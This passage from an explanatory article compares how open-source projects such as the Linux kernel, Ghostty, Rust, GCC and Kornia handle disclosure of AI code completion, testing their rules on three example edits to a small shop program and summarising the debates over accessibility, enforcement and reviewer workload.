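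The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* come close to making the comparison with autocomplete a rule. They apply when a tool, rather than someone who signed off on the patch, has created "a meaningful amount of content". They exempt "typing aids like identifier completion, common boilerplate or trivial pattern completion", along with mechanical changes such as renaming a variable.

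The kernel's guidelines cover, for example, a sorting function from a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up, and changes made with Coccinelle, an older, non-AI tool that edits code by following a script. The kernel's maintainers care how much a tool contributed, whatever kind of tool it was. The guidelines ask contributors to be open about where the content came from, and suggest describing the tools, the prompts and the affected parts of the code. A maintainer may treat the patch like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it.

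The Community Health Toolkit's *AI Assistance Guidelines* apply to contributors to free software that health programmes use. Contributors don't have to disclose "simple tab-completion", minor syntax fixes or refactoring that the editor suggests. They do have to disclose generated code and comments, and AI help with understanding how the software is structured. The guidelines don't define "simple", but advise contributors to disclose when in doubt.

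The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a free graphics editor, is closest to Liu's rule. It exempts completion of single lines "you would have otherwise written yourself". It allows snippets of under 40 lines from a chat assistant if the contributor discloses them, while submitting changes written by agents can get the contributor banned. Only the contributor can know what they would otherwise have written, and the earlier studies suggest that even they can be mistaken once they have seen the suggestion.

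### Rules that include it

Ghostty, a program for typing commands, seems to have first exempted short completions from its AI disclosure rule and later included them. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* says Hashimoto, Ghostty's founder, introduced the rule in August 2025 because maintainers needed to judge how much attention to give each pull request. In *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs*, Bulatov paraphrased Ghostty's notice for the code editor Zed. Zed's version exempts trivial tab-completion "limited to single keywords or short phrases". That exception probably came from Ghostty, though Bulatov could have added it.

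Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy*, which Hashimoto brought in on 22 January 2026, no longer exempts short completions. Outside contributors must now disclose all AI use "in any form", including the name of the tool and the extent of its help, and must be able to explain their changes without using AI. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*, Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh (2026), attributed the change to agents, which had made bad work so easy to submit that the amount had grown tenfold or more. Nothing in his explanation concerns completion, so short completions seem to have lost their exemption because of what other people were doing with agents.

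The Rust programming language has the most detailed rules. In August 2026 five of its teams adopted an *LLM Usage Policy* (an LLM is a large language model) for rust-lang/rust, the main repository for the compiler and standard library. The policy classifies changes by how much choice there was in how to write them, whether the output came from a chat assistant or from completion in an editor. Changes are trivial "if there is no other way to write them ..." are nearly identical, as with a corrected typo or a type signature that existing code dictates. Contributors may use a model for trivial changes but must disclose it.

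Code that involves more choice falls under an experiment with much stricter conditions. A reviewer must agree in advance to look at it, and both the reviewer and the contributor must commit to understanding it fully. The code needs thorough tests and, unless the contributor belongs to the Rust organisation, must be very unlikely to weaken the compiler's safety guarantees. If model-created changes make up more than half of the changes merged in six weeks, the teams stop merging model-created changes for at least ten days.

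Documentation gets no such experiment. Contributors may not submit model-created documentation, error messages or non-trivial comments, and the policy counts as non-trivial any comment that documents a piece of code for its users. Suppose the shop program followed these rules and ghost text supplied the middle line here:

```python
    def average_price(self):
        """Return the average price of items in the cart."""
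        return sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)
```

The programmer would have to write that sentence personally, although the experiment might allow a model to write a much longer function. Ghost text often includes such sentences, so a contributor who thinks of it only as a typing aid could easily break this rule.

Under the Rust project's definition, editing a model's text doesn't change who created it, however extensive the edits. But a contributor may privately ask a model for several solutions, learn from them and then write a new one from scratch without disclosing anything. The rule therefore covers the text a model supplies but not the model's influence on the design.

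### Three edits to the shop program

Projects use roughly four tests, based on the tool, the amount of text, the amount of choice and whether the contributor can explain the code. The tests give different results for three edits that a programmer can make by pressing Tab.

In one edit, the programmer types `self.pr` and the editor completes `prices`. In another, the programmer types the first line of a method and ghost text supplies the rest:

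```python
    def total_with_shipping(self):
        subtotal = sum(self.prices)
        if subtotal == 0:
            return 0
        if subtotal >= 50:
            shipping = 0
        else:
            shipping = 5
        total = subtotal + shipping
        return round(total, 2)
```

The last edit is a rename. The programmer changes `prices` to `items` once, and next edit suggestions repeat the change on 20 other lines.

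| Test | Completed name | Ten-line method | Rename on 20 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (Ghostty, 2026) | Disclose if AI proposed it | Disclose | Disclose if AI proposed it |
| Amount (15 lines) | Trivial | Trivial | Over the limit |
| Choice (Rust) | Trivial, but disclose | Needs a willing reviewer in advance | Trivial, but disclose |
| Explanation (kernel, Ghostty) | Easy to pass | Depends on the contributor | Easy to pass |

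The tool test is simple to apply if the contributor knows which part of the editor produced the text, but many won't know when a menu mixes names from static analysis with names from a model.

Hora and colleagues report that the 15-line limit comes from the game engine Godot, which presumes that anything shorter is trivial unless shown otherwise. Godot also considers complexity and risk, so a long rename needn't count as substantial. The project otherwise restricts AI to "menial things" such as code completion and find-and-replace (Godot Engine, 2026).

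The project behind GCC, a widely used compiler, has a similar threshold. It declines contributions with about 15 lines or more of model-generated text, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), because that is roughly where copyright starts to matter. A line count may suit that purpose, but it's a poor guide to oversight. The shipping method falls under the limit even though it contains several decisions, while the rename exceeds it with none after the first line. A line limit also works badly for completion, because suggestions are short but add up. Someone who accepts 20 suggestions of three lines each has accepted 60 lines.

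Rust's test handles both edits better. The rename is trivial at any length, but another programmer could have written the shipping method in many ways, for instance by charging shipping on a cart that contains only a free sample. The policy's background reading also includes copyright law, but the policy borrows the idea of originality from it, not length. A reviewer can apply this test by looking at the code, without knowing what the contributor was thinking.

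This makes it stricter than Liu's rule. Even if Liu had all ten lines of the method in mind before the suggestion appeared, they would not be trivial. Of Liu's two examples, the remaining arguments of a function call would usually pass, but an `else` branch would pass only if the rest of the code left little doubt about what the branch should do.

Any test that looks for patterns can misjudge repeated edits. Suppose the programmer makes `average_price` return 0 for an empty cart, and the editor suggests the same check for `cheapest_price`. The kernel's exemption for "trivial pattern completion" might well cover the second check, since copying it looks mechanical. But the shop could then tell customers that its cheapest item is free. Whether an empty cart should return 0 is a separate decision for each method, even though the added lines are identical.

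The explanation test avoids these problems because it applies to the person. A maintainer can ask why a subtotal of zero means free shipping, and a contributor who never noticed that line will struggle to answer. Such questions are useful because, in the comprehension experiments, people tended to know accepted code less well than code they had written. It also doesn't matter how the contributor came to understand the code. Ghostty's contributor guide, for example, suggests questioning an agent about the change until all its effects are clear.

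Its weakness is the extra work for reviewers, who have to think of the question and judge the answer. Some contributors also paste the question into a model and post the output.

### Should anyone have to disclose a completion?

In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the project's discussion thread, a participant with repetitive strain injury in both wrists objected to the rule on accessibility grounds. Completion reduces keystrokes, and the participant saw it as quite different from an agent writing code on its own. A later post compared such use to the old IntelliSense menu, because the writer knew "exactly what I want to write" and the tool "saves my wrists". The writer admitted that completion had also supplied an obscure command they didn't know.

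One commenter called the disclosure requirement for trivial completions "probably overboard" and was open to relaxing it. Others pointed out that "completion" now covers a wide range of tools. One said it could mean better ranking of existing names, or a model that modifies the whole project at each press of Tab. Another had seen Copilot suggest edits across several functions, some of them subtly wrong, and wouldn't assume that its completions were always insignificant.

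The policy lets the injured contributor keep using Tab for trivial text if they add a short note. It is harder on someone who has planned a ten-line function in detail and wants to avoid typing it, because that person must first find a willing reviewer. A participant in the thread would allow speech-to-text without disclosure if it only transcribes the speaker's words. A completion that matches the intended line adds just as little, but this is harder to verify. Dictation software can only write down what the person has already said, whereas a completion can appear before the programmer has settled on a line.

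Another contributor, with more than 100 pull requests to Rust over more than a decade, argued that the project should judge contributions on merit. The contributor believed that models had improved their work, and found it patronising that a request for review had ended up in a mentoring channel.

Nelson (2026), who wrote the original policy, had already made the main argument on the other side in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Nelson reports that the repository had 1,281 open pull requests and had long had more people willing to write code than to review it. Much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea. A polished pull request used to be a sign that its author had put in effort and understood the code, but it no longer is. Reviewers can still judge a change's merit, but doing so takes time, which they are short of.

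That reply is strong when the contributor is a stranger, but weaker when the contributor has 100 accepted changes, because reviewers can learn a good deal from that record. Some projects already account for this. Ghostty exempts its maintainers from the AI rules because they have shown good judgment, and the Rust project warns new contributors to expect closer scrutiny.

Contributors who disclose AI use can also lose goodwill. A maintainer of Oh My Zsh, a popular collection of command-line settings, once used Copilot to help update a few links. Robby on Rails' *Humans in the Loop* (2026) recounts that some users then wrote to say they were giving up the software. Rust's policy lists almost exactly this kind of change as trivial. If disclosing such a change can drive users away, contributors have a reason not to disclose it.

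Maintainers can rarely catch contributors who break rules on AI use. Bevy, a game engine project, tried banning all AI-generated contributions and found that it could not enforce the ban fairly or reliably. The Rust teams accept that parts of their policy are unenforceable. Nelson defends a clear rule anyway, because moderators can decide whether someone broke it without guessing at their intentions. LWN reports that in the kernel's debate, Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the policy was, and saw that as a reason to encourage openness.

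If everyone did comply, notes about tiny completions could make it harder for reviewers to find the pull requests that need attention. Suppose 70 of 100 pull requests contain some AI completion, and in 10 of those the contributor can't explain part of the code. If all 70 carry the same note, one in seven of the labeled pull requests has this problem. If the project exempted trivial completions and only 20 carried the note, including all 10 problem cases, the proportion would rise to one in two.

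But an exemption relies on contributors to recognise what is trivial, and those who understand least may be the worst at it. The struggling student who dismissed Copilot's suggestions as autocomplete had pasted in a whole program from ChatGPT. If four of the ten contributors made that mistake, reviewers would get no warning about the code from those four. Members of the Lean community (2025), which maintains a large library of computer-checked mathematics, disagreed about who should decide whether the AI's part was worth mentioning. One was content to leave it to the author of the pull request, while another wanted the reviewer to judge.

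Some projects avoid part of this problem by asking how much AI did, not only whether it was used. Kornia, a computer-vision library, has contributors choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and counts autocomplete as "AI-assisted". PicoClaw, another project that Hora and colleagues describe, groups changes where AI only offered suggestions with changes made without AI. Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the boundary between assisted and generated code is fuzzy, and they don't penalise contributors who choose the wrong category.
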